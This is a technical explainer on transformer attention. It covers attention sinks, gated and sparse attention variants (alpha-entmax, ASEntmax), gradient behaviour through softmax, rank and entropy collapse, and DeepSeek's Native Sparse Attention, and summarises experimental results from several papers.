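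Softmax forces heads to put unneeded attention somewhere, but it doesn't explain why they so often have attention they don't need. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) proposed that sinks protect a model from over-mixing, the repeated blending of token vectors that can end in rank collapse. A sink lets a head leave the vectors nearly unchanged. When they changed a single token in the input of Gemma 7B, the change spread less to other tokens if the sink was present. Deeper models and longer contexts allow more mixing, so they should need stronger sinks. Barbero and colleagues did find stronger sinks in larger models and in models trained on longer texts.

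Sun and colleagues, by contrast, found that training length had little effect on the share of sink heads. It stayed between 42 and 46 per cent in 7-billion-parameter models trained on inputs of up to 256, 1,024 or 4,096 tokens. The share fell when they left early positions out of the loss, so that the model was never trained to predict a token from a short context. It was 13 per cent when the loss covered only positions 1,024 to 4,096, and 1.2 per cent for positions 2,048 to 4,096. They concluded that sinks mainly help with short-range prediction, by letting a head ignore distant text when only nearby tokens are useful.

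This is hard to reconcile with the claim that longer contexts by themselves call for more sinks, since over-mixing should be at least as much of a problem at position 3,000 as at position 100. But Sun and colleagues measured sinks on samples of web text. If those samples were short, they tested the models at positions that training had left out, which would weaken the evidence. Measuring sinks separately by position in these models would help settle the question.

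Another of their results fits both views. When they gave each head a gate that could turn its output down depending on the current token, the share of sink heads fell from 46 to 6.4 per cent without worsening perplexity. A gate that depended only on position left the share at 41 per cent. Models therefore seem to learn sinks as a way to turn down a head's output when the architecture doesn't provide one. The evidence for this function is stronger than the evidence for any single reason why models use it so much.

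Massive activations are one way to produce an attention sink, but models can form sinks without them. Sun and colleagues added a second normalisation after each block, called sandwich normalisation. The largest activations fell from 3,818 to 520, but the share of sink heads stayed at 45 per cent.

### Models that don't need a sink

The simplest alternative is to add a term to the softmax denominator that belongs to no token:

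pⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / (exp(b) + exp(s₁) + … + exp(sᵢ))

The weights can then add up to less than 1. Setting b = 6 gives exactly the same result as the earlier example, without the extra token. Setting b = 0 makes the added term 1, which is known as softmax-off-by-one. This version would reduce the output in the "hungry" row only to 97 per cent, so a head can switch off only by pushing all its scores well below zero.

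Xiao and colleagues trained small models with softmax-off-by-one and found that they still relied on the first tokens in their input. When the cache held none of these tokens, perplexity rose to 29,214. Placing a special token at the start of every training text worked better. With that token and 1,023 recent ones in the cache, perplexity was 18.01, while an ordinary model needed several first tokens to reach 18.05.

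Gu and colleagues gave each head a learned key with a value fixed at zero. After this change, no head used the first token as a sink, 73 per cent of heads used the new key as one instead, and the loss hardly changed. This is direct evidence that a sink works without contributing any content.

A learned sink doesn't always replace the first token as the attention sink. OpenAI built a learned sink into GPT-OSS, and Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026) report in *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* that the model's real tokens have neither sinks nor massive activations. In a test described in *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026), however, the learned sink took over in some heads, while the first token remained the sink in others. The developers left the learned sink out of their final design, partly because it added parameters and complexity.

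Gated attention provides the switch directly. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, multiplied each head's output Y by a gate:

Y′ = Y ⊙ σ(XW)

Here X is the vector of the current token after normalisation, W is a learned matrix, and σ is the sigmoid function, which produces numbers between 0 and 1. The symbol ⊙ means that each entry of the output has its own gate.

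In a mixture-of-experts model with 15 billion parameters, the gate cut the first token's average share of attention from 46.7 to 4.8 per cent and lowered perplexity from 6.03 to 5.76. Adding query heads or experts with at least as many parameters as the gate lowered perplexity only to about 5.95. The gate has to be able to close, since restricting it to values between 0.5 and 1 left the first token's share at 45.1 per cent. A gate whose values didn't depend on the input left it at 36.4 per cent.

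Gating also made training more stable. In a 48-layer model trained on a trillion tokens, the ungated version diverged at a learning rate of 0.008, while the gated version reached a perplexity of 7.08. The ungated version's best perplexity, at a lower learning rate, was 7.36.

The extra stability probably comes from smaller activations rather than the absence of sinks. Gating reduced the average of the largest activations in each layer from 1,053 to 94, and Qiu, Wang and colleagues suggest that this limits rounding errors in the 16-bit arithmetic used for training. In a shorter run, sandwich normalisation also let the ordinary model train at the higher learning rate, and Sun and colleagues found that this normalisation leaves sinks in place.

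Suppressing large activations without replacing their function can make training worse. Qiu, Huang and colleagues capped activations in a model with 2 billion parameters. Training diverged with a cap of 100, and the loss rose from 1.964 to 1.970 with a cap of 1,000. A gated model trained successfully even with a cap of 10. The researchers argue that models use extreme values to rescale their other activations and that a gate can do part of this rescaling.

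On long inputs, the advantage of gating depended on how the model had reached its context length. Qiu, Wang and colleagues trained models with and without gating on texts of 32,000 tokens, then extended the context to 128,000 with YaRN, without further training. The table gives the models' scores on RULER.

| Input length | Ordinary attention | Gated attention |
|---|---|---|
| 32,000, before YaRN | 79.5 | 79.8 |
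| 32,000, after YaRN | 37.9 | 72.9 |
| 64,000, after YaRN | 37.5 | 66.6 |
| 128,000, after YaRN | 31.7 | 58.8 |

The two models performed almost equally at the length they were trained on, so sinks did no visible harm there. The gap opened when YaRN changed the attention scores. Qiu, Wang and colleagues suspect that a sink depends on a delicate balance of scores that YaRN upsets, whereas a gate doesn't depend on attention scores. The gate also makes the model more expressive in other ways, which could also explain the gap.

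Removing sinks also changes measurements of sparsity. The "hungry" row has an effective number of 1.2 with its extra token and 2.1 without it, although the four words keep the same proportions. A gated model can therefore appear to have less sparse attention than an ordinary one even if both attend to the same tokens apart from the sink. The same is true of models trained with explicit sparse attention, which can also reduce attention to sinks.

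### How far stacked windows reach

StreamingLLM applies a window to an already trained model. Other models use sliding-window attention from the start of training, so each token attends only to the last w tokens. Gu and colleagues found that in such models the first token of the text is a sink for tokens whose window includes it, but the oldest token in a later token's window does not become a sink. With small windows, no sinks formed. A model trained this way should therefore not collapse when the first token leaves the window.

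Information can still travel further than one window. With a window of w tokens, a token in the first layer receives information from up to w − 1 positions back. In the second layer, it attends to tokens that have gathered information from their own windows, which adds up to another w − 1 positions. After L layers, information can come from up to L(w − 1) positions back, or about 131,000 for a window of 4,096 tokens and 32 layers.

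The practical reach is much shorter than the maximum, because information has to pass through several intermediate tokens and weakens at each step. Barbero and colleagues bounded the influence of one token on another by summing all the paths between them through the layers, each weighted by the product of the attention weights along it. Shorter distances have many more paths than the maximum distance, which is covered only by the path that takes the longest possible step in every layer. If attention is even across a 4,096-token window, that path's weight over 32 layers is (1/4,096)³², or about 10⁻¹¹⁶.

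The residual connection shortens the reach further. If a tenth of each layer's output comes from attention, spread evenly over the window, and the rest comes from the token's own vector, information moves an average of about 205 tokens per layer. Over 32 layers that adds up to about 6,550 tokens, or 1.6 windows, compared with about 65,500 tokens if attention supplied the whole output. Sinks have a similar effect. When a head gives 93 per cent of its attention to a sink, 7 per cent is left for other tokens, and two such steps in a row pass on about half a per cent.

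A trained model could do better by concentrating its attention on a few relay tokens. But a relay token has to store a fact before the question about it arrives, in a fixed-size vector that the model also uses to predict the next token. In the recall test by Xiao and colleagues, the cached tokens had computed their keys and values while older text was still in the cache. With 32 layers and a cache of 2,048 tokens, an answer could in principle have been relayed across about 65,000 tokens, but accuracy was already zero at a distance of 2,300 tokens.

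That model had learned with full attention, so it had never needed relays. A model trained with windows might learn to use them, and its reach could then exceed one window, though it would still fall well short of the limit. A single layer of full attention removes the limit, because any token can then attend directly to any earlier one, but that layer must keep the whole text in its cache.

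## Gradients through concentrated and spread-out attention

When a language model makes a wrong prediction, training can correct an attention layer by changing the information an earlier token passes on or by changing how much attention that token receives. If nearly all the attention falls on one token, training can still correct what that token passes on, but there is almost no gradient for moving attention elsewhere. If attention spreads evenly over thousands of tokens, both corrections are tiny for each token.

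### Two routes to an earlier token

The value route is simpler. The value vⱼ of token j receives the gradient pⱼg, where pⱼ is the token's attention weight and g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the head's output o.

The score route is less direct, because raising one token's score also lowers the weights of all the others. Differentiating softmax gives

∂pⱼ/∂sⱼ = pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)

∂pⱼ/∂sₖ = −pⱼpₖ for any other token k

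Together these numbers form the softmax Jacobian, diag(p) − ppᵀ. In the "hungry" row, adding 0.1 to the score of "cat" raises its weight by about 0.023. Of this increase, 0.015 comes from "hungry", 0.006 from "The" and 0.002 from "looked".

The effect of each weight on the loss is g · vⱼ. Combining this with the Jacobian gives the gradient for a token's score:

∂L/∂sⱼ = pⱼ(g · vⱼ − g · o)

The bracket compares the token's value with the head's current output. Suppose the value of "cat" would reduce the loss, with g · v = −1, and the other three values would make no difference. The gradient for the score of "cat" is then 0.64 × (−1 + 0.64) = −0.23, so training raises that score. If "looked" were the useful token instead, its gradient would be only 0.03 × (−1 + 0.03) ≈ −0.03. The layer therefore learns much more slowly to attend to a useful token that it currently gives little weight.

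Backpropagation multiplies the score's gradient by the query and passes the result to token j's key. It also multiplies the score's gradient by the key and passes that result to the query. Both results then continue to the matrices that produced the key and the query.

### Where the score route is strongest

The diagonal term p(1 − p) shows how strongly a token's weight responds to its own score.

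| Token | Value route, p | Score route, p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| One of two equal tokens | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| A token with nearly all the attention | 0.99 | 0.0099 |
| Its only rival | 0.01 | 0.0099 |
| One of 8,192 equal tokens | 0.00012 | 0.00012 |

The gradient through the attention scores is small both when attention is concentrated on one token and when it is spread evenly over many. If one token has a weight of 0.99, raising its score can add at most 0.01 to that weight, and a competing token's weight is so small that a slight rise in its score barely changes it. If attention is spread evenly, each token's weight is so small that changing one score barely changes the output.

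A longer input can therefore strengthen or weaken the score route. In the earlier example, the relevant token scored 8 points higher than all the others. Its p(1 − p) is 0.07 among 256 tokens, 0.20 among 8,192 and 0.02 among 131,072. The maximum of 0.25 comes at about 3,000 tokens, where the relevant token receives half of the attention.

The tiny gradients in an even row can also add up, because the query receives the sum of all the score gradients, each multiplied by its token's key. If 800 of the 8,192 tokens are useful and their keys share a feature, their contributions along that feature add up to about 0.09, compared with 0.00012 for a single useful token. Spread-out attention is therefore a serious obstacle mainly when the model has to find a few relevant tokens in a long text. In a concentrated row, the other tokens' gradients stay small even when summed, because those tokens hold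 so little weight in total.

Kedia, Zaidi and colleagues (2024) derived in *Transformers Get Stable* how gradient size changes in each part of a transformer. In simplified form, if the scores in a row are uncorrelated, backpropagating through softmax multiplies the variance of the gradient by about exp(σ²)/n², where σ is the standard deviation of the scores and n is the number of tokens. For 8,192 tokens, the typical gradient is then about 55 times as large with σ = 3 as with σ = 1.

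This is consistent with the claim that concentration shrinks the gradient through the scores, because the formula describes rows in which attention is still fairly spread out. In those rows, a wider range of scores lifts some weights well above 1/n and makes the row more responsive. The growth has to stop because p(1 − p) can't exceed 0.25, and it reverses once a single token dominates.

Before that point, large scores can cause gradients to explode instead of vanish. When Kedia and colleagues initialised the query and key matrices at twice their usual values, gradients grew 10,000-fold as they passed back through a 192-layer model. They use this to explain the 2023 finding by Dehghani and colleagues that large query and key values destabilised training and required an extra normalisation.

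### Rank collapse and entropy collapse

Training can fail at either extreme, through rank collapse, in which all token vectors become nearly alike, or entropy collapse, in which one or a few tokens get nearly all of a query's attention. The term "rank collapse" comes from linear algebra, where a matrix whose rows are all multiples of one another has rank 1.

The score gradient shows why rank collapse is so damaging. If all the values are the same, the output equals that value, so the bracket g · vⱼ − g · o is zero for every token. Changing the attention weights then can't alter the output, and the layer's queries and keys get no gradient, however sharp or even its attention is.

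Dong and colleagues proved in 2021 that a network made only of attention layers collapses in this way extremely fast, at a rate doubly exponential in the number of layers. Residual connections slow the process by adding each token's own vector back in. Giorlandino and Goldt calculated how strong these connections need to be, for networks with random initial parameters. They summarised the result in a trainability diagram with two axes:

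- The first is the spread of the initial attention scores, measured as their standard deviation divided by √(ln n). Above √2, the first layer is in entropy collapse. This is the same threshold as σ = √(2 ln n) for normally distributed scores.
- The second is the residual strength α, the factor that multiplies a token's vector before the layer adds the attention output to it. If α is too small for the number of layers, the tokens become alike before they reach the top.

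A model should be trainable only if its scores are below the first threshold and its residual strength is above the second. Stronger residual connections can prevent rank collapse, but they can't repair entropy collapse. The first threshold doesn't depend on depth, while the required residual strength rises with the number of layers.

We can calculate the effect of α for a layer below the entropy threshold. Let ρ be the average cosine between two tokens, which is 0 for unrelated tokens and 1 for identical ones. With the initial value matrices that Giorlandino and Goldt used, one attention block changes it to

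ρ′ = ρ(0.2 + α²) / (0.2ρ + α²)

While ρ is small, the block raises it by 20 per cent if α = 1 and by 5 per cent if α = 2. Repeated 60 times, these rates would multiply the similarity by about 56,000 and by 19. (It can't exceed 1, and the feed-forward blocks add some similarity of their own.)

To test the diagram, they trained BERT-style models, in which every token attends to the whole text and the model fills in missing words, on a collection of simple stories called TinyStories. With 60 layers and a standard small initialisation, the model failed to train at α = 1 but trained at 1.5 and 2. With a score spread of 1.8, above the entropy threshold, models failed at all three values, even though they had only 12 layers, shallow enough to rule out rank collapse as the cause.

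Another simple change that helped was subtracting the average value vector from the attention layer's output, which removes the part that all tokens share. In a preliminary experiment, a 30-layer model with this change trained in a setting where the ordinary version failed. Kedia and colleagues found that dropout, which sets random entries to zero during training, also keeps token vectors from becoming identical, as does scaling down the output of each block in a deep model. With their full scheme of initialisation and scaling, they trained models with up to 1,000 layers.

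Giorlandino and Goldt also calculated the gradient for the query and key matrices at the start of training. It goes to zero as the input grows everywhere below the entropy threshold, even if the tokens are all different. Measurements with 2,048 to 8,192 tokens agreed with this for score spreads up to half the threshold. But their printed formula can't be right for very concentrated attention, because when one token holds all the weight and the tokens are unrelated, it gives the gradient a negative squared length, while the Jacobian gives zero.

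According to this result, the query and key gradients should vanish in the only models that train successfully. But the calculation assumes that all pairs of tokens are equally similar. At the first training step, the token vectors get a gradient through the residual connections, which makes some pairs more similar than others. The query and key matrices can then start to learn too.

Entropy collapse has been known as a practical problem for longer. In 2023, Zhai and colleagues linked it to unstable training and proposed a modified attention layer to prevent it. Giorlandino and Goldt explain that if the scores are very large from the start, each query attends to a few tokens determined by the random initial parameters, and escaping this state would take prohibitively long.

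That explains slow learning better than instability. The instability may come from the large query and key matrices themselves. When two tokens have nearly equal scores, a small change to these matrices can move almost all of the attention from one to the other. Consistent with this, lowering the learning rate from 0.0005 to 0.0001 in a one-layer model partly relieved the entropy collapse.

In ordinary models, attention began almost uniform because the standard initialisation had a score spread of about 0.02. It would have to sharpen a great deal during training before its entropy collapsed.

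The theory needs some adjustment for language models that predict the next token, because their causal mask lets the first tokens average over very few tokens. These early tokens remain distinct, so rank collapse affects only later ones. In an untrained 50-layer model with inputs of about 200 tokens, the theory's predictions matched the last 50 tokens well but not the first 50.

### Gradients that survive without useful learning

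Chen and colleagues also studied gradients in their equal-angle model, with a cosine of ρ between tokens and scores multiplied by γ ln n. They considered a single layer without a residual connection. The quantity they calculated is the mean squared singular value of the layer's Jacobian, which measures how much of a typical gradient passes back through the layer. For token vectors of length 1 with d entries, it has three limits as n grows:

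| Value of γ | Mean squared singular value | For d = 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1/(1 − ρ) | 0 | 0 |
| Exactly 1/(1 − ρ) | (1 − 1/d)/4 | 0.25 |
| Above 1/(1 − ρ) | 1 − 1/d | 0.98 |

Below the threshold, no single token has much effect on the average that the layer outputs. Above it, almost the whole gradient survives, but only because each token attends to itself. Chen and colleagues show that the surviving gradient is exactly that of normalising each vector separately, so the gradient between any two different tokens goes to zero.

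A large gradient above the threshold therefore doesn't indicate useful learning, because the purpose of attention is to connect different tokens, and a residual connection already carries each token's own gradient past the layer. The value of one quarter at the threshold also comes from tokens attending to themselves, because each token's attention to itself is one half, which is then squared.

Chen and colleagues also proved a version for tokens whose cosines vary between two limits. Above the upper threshold, the result is the same. Below the lower one, they proved only that the measure is at most about 4γ²(ln n)²/d. They describe this bound as small for typical models, but its size depends on d. With γ = 1 and 131,072 tokens, it is 0.14 for vectors of 4,096 entries and 4.3 for vectors of 128 entries, a common size for a single head. A bound of 4.3 is uninformative because the measure is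 only about 1 even for the near-identity layer.

The results were clearer in simulations with random vectors, where the measure stayed close to zero for small γ and approached 1 − 1/d for large γ. The change was abrupt when the vectors had many entries and gradual when they had few. The theorems don't cover the most interesting case for a language model, the middle phase in which each token attends to a small group of similar tokens.

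### Alpha-entmax and the number of paths

In a softmax model with n tokens and L layers, a gradient can follow on the order of n^L paths from one token to another. A distant token's influence shares these paths with the influence of all the other tokens, and the resulting loss of signal is called over-squashing. Vasylenko and colleagues argue that sparse attention reduces this loss by removing most of the paths.

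They use alpha-entmax, whose general formula gives a token with score s the weight

p = max(0, (α − 1)s − τ)^(1/(α − 1))

where the threshold τ makes the weights add up to 1. As α approaches 1, the function turns into softmax. With α = 2 it is called sparsemax, and "cat" gets all of the attention in the "hungry" row.

The cutoff of 2 points for α = 1.5 shrinks when several tokens tie for the highest score. If k tokens tie, any token at least 2/√k points below them gets zero attention weight. The cutoff is 0.25 points when 64 tokens tie and about 0.02 points when 8,192 do.

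If each query gives non-zero weight to only s tokens, the number of paths falls from the order of n^L to the order of s^L. For n = 256 tokens and L = 8 layers, n^L is about 2 × 10¹⁹. With s = 5, s^L is 390,625.

The derivation follows one by Barbero and colleagues (2024). Like the estimate for stacked windows, it adds up the products of the attention weights along all paths, which gives an upper limit on the gradient between two tokens. The derivation treats the attention weights as fixed, so the limit covers the value route but not the score route.

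Without residual connections, the products of the attention weights along all paths that end at one token add up to exactly 1, whether attention is sparse or dense. Sparse attention divides that total among fewer source tokens, so fewer paths don't necessarily mean a stronger gradient. If attention is spread evenly over 256 tokens, ignoring the causal mask, each source gets 1/256, or about 0.004. If each query instead attends equally to 5 tokens, a source on a single path gets about 0.000003, a source on many paths can get far more than 0.004, and a source on none gets nothing. The model benefits only if the remaining paths lead to the right tokens.

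Vasylenko and colleagues measured the gradients in 8-layer models trained to copy. Each 256-token input began with random tokens followed by a separator, and the model had to reproduce the random tokens after the separator. With alpha-entmax, the gradient at the input of a layer was up to six times as large as with softmax, and the difference was clearest in the early layers. In the first layer, fewer than 5 tokens per query were active on average.

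The smaller number of paths may not be the cause, because alpha-entmax also has a stronger score route. Differentiating its formula for α = 1.5 gives the response of a token's weight to its own score:

| Row | Softmax | Alpha-entmax, α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Two equal tokens | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| 0.99 against 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.091 |
| Even over 64 tokens | 0.015 | 0.12 |
| Even over 8,192 tokens | 0.00012 | 0.011 |

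For the same attention weights, alpha-entmax passes back a larger gradient than softmax in every row. This advantage ends abruptly when one token takes all of the attention, because both gradients are then zero.

Larger gradients also don't prove better learning, since models can evidently learn to copy without them. In a separate experiment, softmax models with only two layers copied perfectly at the training length of 64 tokens and still copied 96 per cent of inputs correctly at 32 times that length.

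Vasylenko and colleagues also show that alpha-entmax can preserve a distinction that softmax loses. They compare an input that ends with a certain token once and an input that ends with it twice. Under softmax, the final vectors of the two inputs become identical as the rest of the text grows. In one constructed example with sparsemax, that token gets all of the attention if it appears twice but only about half if it appears once, at any length, so the two outputs stay different. This shows that collapse is avoidable, but not that a trained model will avoid it.

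### From 64 tokens to 65,000

Exact zeros can also cause trouble on long inputs. The range of the scores tends to widen as tokens are added, so alpha-entmax may drop tokens that the model needs. Vasylenko and colleagues therefore introduced ASEntmax, which multiplies the scores by

δ + β(ln n)^γ

before applying alpha-entmax. Each head calculates β and γ from the vector of the current token, so it can sharpen its attention on longer inputs with a positive γ or soften it with a negative one. In the experiments, δ was 1.

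They trained small four-layer models on 64-token inputs and tested them on inputs up to 1,024 times as long. The task was to find the values for several given keys, where each key and each value consists of several tokens. The table gives the percentage of answers that were exactly right.

| Method | 64 tokens | 16,384 tokens | 65,536 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 100.0 | 80.2 | 3.0 |
| Softmax over the 32 highest scores | 100.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
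| Scalable-Softmax | 99.9 | 90.6 | 26.7 |
| Alpha-entmax | 100.0 | 66.8 | 9.3 |
| ASEntmax | 100.0 | 99.0 | 95.3 |

Exact zeros alone don't explain ASEntmax's success. Plain alpha-entmax, which produces exact zeros without rescaling, did worse than softmax at 16,384 tokens and only slightly better at 65,536. Scalable-Softmax, which rescales without producing zeros, helped more, but far less than ASEntmax, which does both.

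The experiment is also weak evidence about gradients. All five methods learned the task almost perfectly at the training length, so their gradients were good enough. The methods differed only on longer inputs, as we would expect if dispersion at evaluation caused the errors.

Results on other tasks were more mixed. When six-layer models had to reverse a sequence four times as long as those in training, ASEntmax was right in 96 per cent of cases, alpha-entmax in 29 per cent and softmax in none. Scalable-Softmax copied best, with 96 per cent accuracy at 64 times the training length, against 87 per cent for ASEntmax. No method could sort sequences eight times as long as those in training.

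ASEntmax also had an advantage in language models with 420 million parameters, trained on sequences of 2,048 tokens. At 16,000 tokens, the ASEntmax model found a hidden item in 97 per cent of simple tests, compared with 75 per cent for Scalable-Softmax and about 1 per cent for softmax and plain alpha-entmax. In a harder version of the test, its accuracy at 8,000 tokens was only 25 per cent, still the best result.

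### What a token with zero weight can learn

When a token's attention weight is exactly zero, no gradient passes through its value or its score for that query in that head. The score gets no gradient because a small change in it leaves the weight at zero. Under softmax, even a token with a weight of 0.0001 gets a small gradient if attending to it would reduce the loss.

Gradients can still reach the token in other ways. Other queries and heads may attend to it, and the loss for predicting the next token at its position sends a gradient through its residual stream. Its score can also change indirectly, because all tokens in a head share the same query and key matrices. If training on other texts makes the head give names higher scores, a name below the threshold in this text may rise above it. The threshold may also fall if the highest-scoring tokens lose some of their lead.

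When a token's score crosses the threshold, the token starts to receive gradients and its weight grows smoothly from zero, whereas under a hard top-k rule the weight jumps at the cutoff. But the lack of gradient below the threshold can be an obstacle if a useful token starts there and nothing else in training raises its score.

The position encoding affects how likely a token is to get zero weight. With ALiBi, alpha-entmax gives zero weight to all tokens beyond a certain distance. With RoPE, scores rise and fall with distance, which Vasylenko and colleagues say could create "dead zones" at recurring intervals where tokens get no weight. They gave half of the heads ALiBi and the other half no position encoding, so that distance alone can't exclude a token from every head.

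Results from larger models suggest that this choice matters. Gonçalves and colleagues compared softmax and alpha-entmax in billion-parameter models with either RoPE or the mixed encoding. The table gives average scores on nine short tasks and on RULER at 32,000 tokens.

| Position encoding | Attention | Short tasks | RULER, 32,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoPE | Softmax | 52.5 | 27.3 |
| RoPE | Alpha-entmax | 51.2 | 23.4 |
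| Mixed | Softmax | 53.0 | 36.8 |
| Mixed | Alpha-entmax | 53.1 | 39.4 |

Exact zeros did no visible harm to learning with the mixed encoding. With RoPE, alpha-entmax did worse on both measures. This is consistent with dead zones, but the comparison doesn't show whether the cause was missing gradients in training or missing information at evaluation.

Zero gradients also save computation. The gradient is exactly zero wherever the attention weight is zero, so Gonçalves and colleagues skip every block of token pairs whose weights are all zero when they calculate the gradients. This backward pass takes up most of the training time, and theirs was faster than that of an efficient softmax implementation even on fairly short inputs.

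## Native Sparse Attention

Native Sparse Attention (NSA) is an attention design in which each query attends to summaries of the whole text, to a few selected blocks of tokens in full detail, and to the most recent tokens. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, published it in 2025. "Native" means that the model uses sparse attention from the start of pretraining. Alpha-entmax also makes attention sparse during training, but it computes every attention score first, while NSA skips most of them.

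### Why start in pretraining

Training with full attention optimises a model's parameters for full attention, so removing query-key pairs afterwards moves the model away from what it was trained to do. Yuan and colleagues cite a measurement in which the top 20 per cent of attention scores made up only 70 per cent of the total. They argue that pruning can therefore damage retrieval heads, which find a particular earlier passage and copy from it.

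Pruning a finished model also doesn't reduce the computation needed to train it, even though developers now train on long texts at several stages, from pretraining on long documents to reinforcement learning. Many pruning methods speed up only part of inference. H2O, which evicts cache entries, saves work only while the model generates text, and MInference only while it reads the prompt. Grouped-query attention can cancel some of the savings. If 16 heads share keys and values but each selects its own 1,000 tokens, the processor may have to load the keys and values for up to 16,000 tokens.

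Earlier sparse attention methods were hard to adapt for training. Some chose tokens by clustering or hashing the keys, and gradients can't pass through that choice. Others picked individual tokens scattered across memory, which made the backward pass slow.

### Three branches and a gate

An NSA layer computes attention three times for each query, over three different sets of keys and values, and adds up the results:

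o = g_cmp · o_cmp + g_slc · o_slc + g_win · o_win

The abbreviations stand for compression, selection and window. A small network calculates each gate g, a value between 0 and 1, from the current token's features. The gates don't have to add up to 1, so the layer can turn down all three branches at once without the attention sink that an ordinary head needs to reduce its output.

The compression branch moves a 32-token frame over the text in steps of 16 tokens. At each step, a small learned network φ turns the 32 keys into a single key:

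K_cmp = { φ(k₁₆ᵢ₊₁, …, k₁₆ᵢ₊₃₂) for i = 0, 1, 2, … }

A similar network compresses the values. The frames overlap so that a passage split at the edge of one frame can stay whole in the next. The query then attends to the compressed keys with the usual softmax weights, p_cmp = softmax(q · K_cmp).

These weights also determine which parts of the text the query attends to in detail. The selection branch divides the text into blocks of 64 tokens. Each block overlaps five of the compressed frames, three of them completely and two by half, so its importance score is

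p_slc[j] = p_cmp[4j − 4] + 2p_cmp[4j − 3] + 2p_cmp[4j − 2] + 2p_cmp[4j − 1] + p_cmp[4j]

counting blocks and frames from 1. The layer adds up these scores over all the query heads that share keys and values, so the whole group selects the same blocks and the processor loads each block once. It keeps 16 blocks. Three places always go to the first block of the text, where an attention sink would usually be, and to the two most recent blocks. The other 13 go to the blocks with the highest scores. The query then attends to all 1,024 tokens in the selected blocks.

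Selecting the top blocks passes no gradient back to their scores, so NSA reuses the compression weights as scores. These weights affect the compression branch's output, so the ordinary training loss improves them, and the selection improves with them. This trains the selection only indirectly, since a block whose summary is useful to a query is probably, though not necessarily, worth reading in full.

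The window branch attends to the last 512 tokens. Models learn local patterns fastest, and Yuan and colleagues expected these patterns to dominate training if nearby and distant tokens shared one softmax. They also gave each branch its own keys and values. With shared keys, the gradients from predicting local patterns would also change the keys that the other branches use to find distant text.

### Blocks, memory and speed

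Graphics processors read neighbouring memory addresses much faster than scattered ones, and their matrix units work on whole tiles of numbers, so 64-token blocks suit them. In the model that Yuan and colleagues trained, 16 query heads share each set of keys and values, so the processor can use a block 16 times after loading it. Blocks also suit the attention patterns, since tokens with large attention weights tended to lie close together in a full-attention model of the same size.

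For a query at the end of a 65,536-token text, the three branches need the following numbers of keys.

| Branch | Calculation | Keys |
|---|---|---|
| Compression | (65,536 − 32) / 16 | 4,094 |
| Selection | 16 × 64 | 1,024 |
| Window | 512 | 512 |
| NSA in total | | 5,630 |
| Full attention | | 65,536 |

Yuan and colleagues round the total to 5,632 and calculate, but do not measure, an expected 11.6-fold speedup in generating text, where memory traffic limits speed. They timed the attention step in training on A100 processors at the same length. Compared with FlashAttention-2, an efficient implementation of full attention, NSA was 9.0 times as fast in the forward pass and 6.0 times as fast in the backward pass. The speedup for a whole training step is smaller because the feed-forward blocks take as long as before.

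NSA reads a fixed number of tokens in detail, but the number of summaries grows with the text. At a million tokens, a query attends to about 67,000 keys, nearly all of them compressed. The amount of computation therefore still grows quadratically with the length of the text, and with these settings NSA can never reduce it by more than a factor of 16. NSA doesn't shrink the cache either, because the model has to store every block in case it is selected later.

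### The 27-billion-parameter comparison

Yuan and colleagues trained two mixture-of-experts models, one with full attention and one with NSA. Each has 27 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active for each token. They report 260 billion tokens of pretraining text in one place and 270 billion in another. They pretrained the models on texts 8,000 tokens long, then trained them further on 32,000-token texts. For the mathematics test, they then trained both models on 10 billion tokens of reasoning generated by DeepSeek-R1.

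| Test | Full attention | NSA |
|---|---|---|
| Average of nine general benchmarks | 0.443 | 0.456 |
| LongBench (long documents) | 0.437 | 0.469 |
| AIME 2024 (mathematics), answers up to 8,192 tokens | 0.046 | 0.121 |
| AIME 2024, answers up to 16,384 tokens | 0.092 | 0.146 |

NSA also had a lower training loss throughout pretraining, and it found a hidden sentence at every position in texts of 64,000 tokens. On LongBench it led in seven of ten tasks. Its largest gain, from 0.350 to 0.437, was on questions that require combining facts from several documents.

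Pretraining was only moderately sparse. A query in the middle of an 8,192-token text has 4,096 tokens available, and NSA uses about 1,790 keys, or 44 per cent. On prompts of up to 1,024 tokens, the 16 selected blocks cover the whole prompt, so NSA skips nothing. Yuan and colleagues suggest that sparse pretraining teaches a model to filter out noise, which could help on short prompts too. But NSA also adds gates and extra keys and values, and gates alone lowered perplexity in experiments by Qiu, Wang and colleagues. A full-attention model with the same additions would have distinguished the effect of sparsity from the effect of the additions.

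Native Sparse Attention also reports results for the full-attention model pruned to 2,560 tokens per query, about what NSA uses on average at 32,000 tokens. Choosing the tokens by their exact attention scores lowered the LongBench average from 0.437 to 0.423. Quest, the best of the practical methods, reached 0.392. Pruning a trained model therefore does some harm even with a perfect ranking of the tokens, but that loss of 0.014 is much smaller than NSA's lead of 0.046 over the pruned model.

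Each comparison uses one trained model per condition. Models of the same design come out slightly different when their random initial parameters differ, and Yuan and colleagues didn't measure by how much. HumanEval, one of the nine general benchmarks, has 164 programming problems, so NSA's lead of 0.348 to 0.335 amounts to only two problems. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, and the larger of the two gaps corresponds to only about two more correct answers per attempt at the whole set. The training loss is stronger evidence because it averages over far more predictions. One pair of models is enough to show that a model of this size can train stably with NSA and without a large loss of quality, but not that sparse attention makes a model better.

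Yuan and colleagues tried other ways of selecting blocks on a 3-billion-parameter model. One method used extra queries and keys to predict each block's importance and trained them with an additional loss. Another, modelled on Quest, compared the query with the smallest and largest key entries in each block and needed no extra parameters. Both ended with a higher loss than NSA, even when the parameter-free method started with 1,000 steps of full attention. The team rejected clustering for practical reasons, including the need to recompute the clusters during training. These results are weak evidence about other implementations of the same ideas, since *MiniMax Sparse Attention* later used an additional loss successfully in a much larger model.

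### Independent tests

Other groups have reproduced parts of these results. *Optimizing Native Sparse Attention with Latent Attention and Local Global Alternating Strategies* (2025) reports that NSA reaches lower losses than full attention. To separate the branches' effects, it compares models with 340 million parameters trained on 15 billion tokens, one without the window branch and one without the selection branch. It concludes that compression mainly supports selection, and proposes alternating between window layers and selection layers instead of running every branch in every layer.

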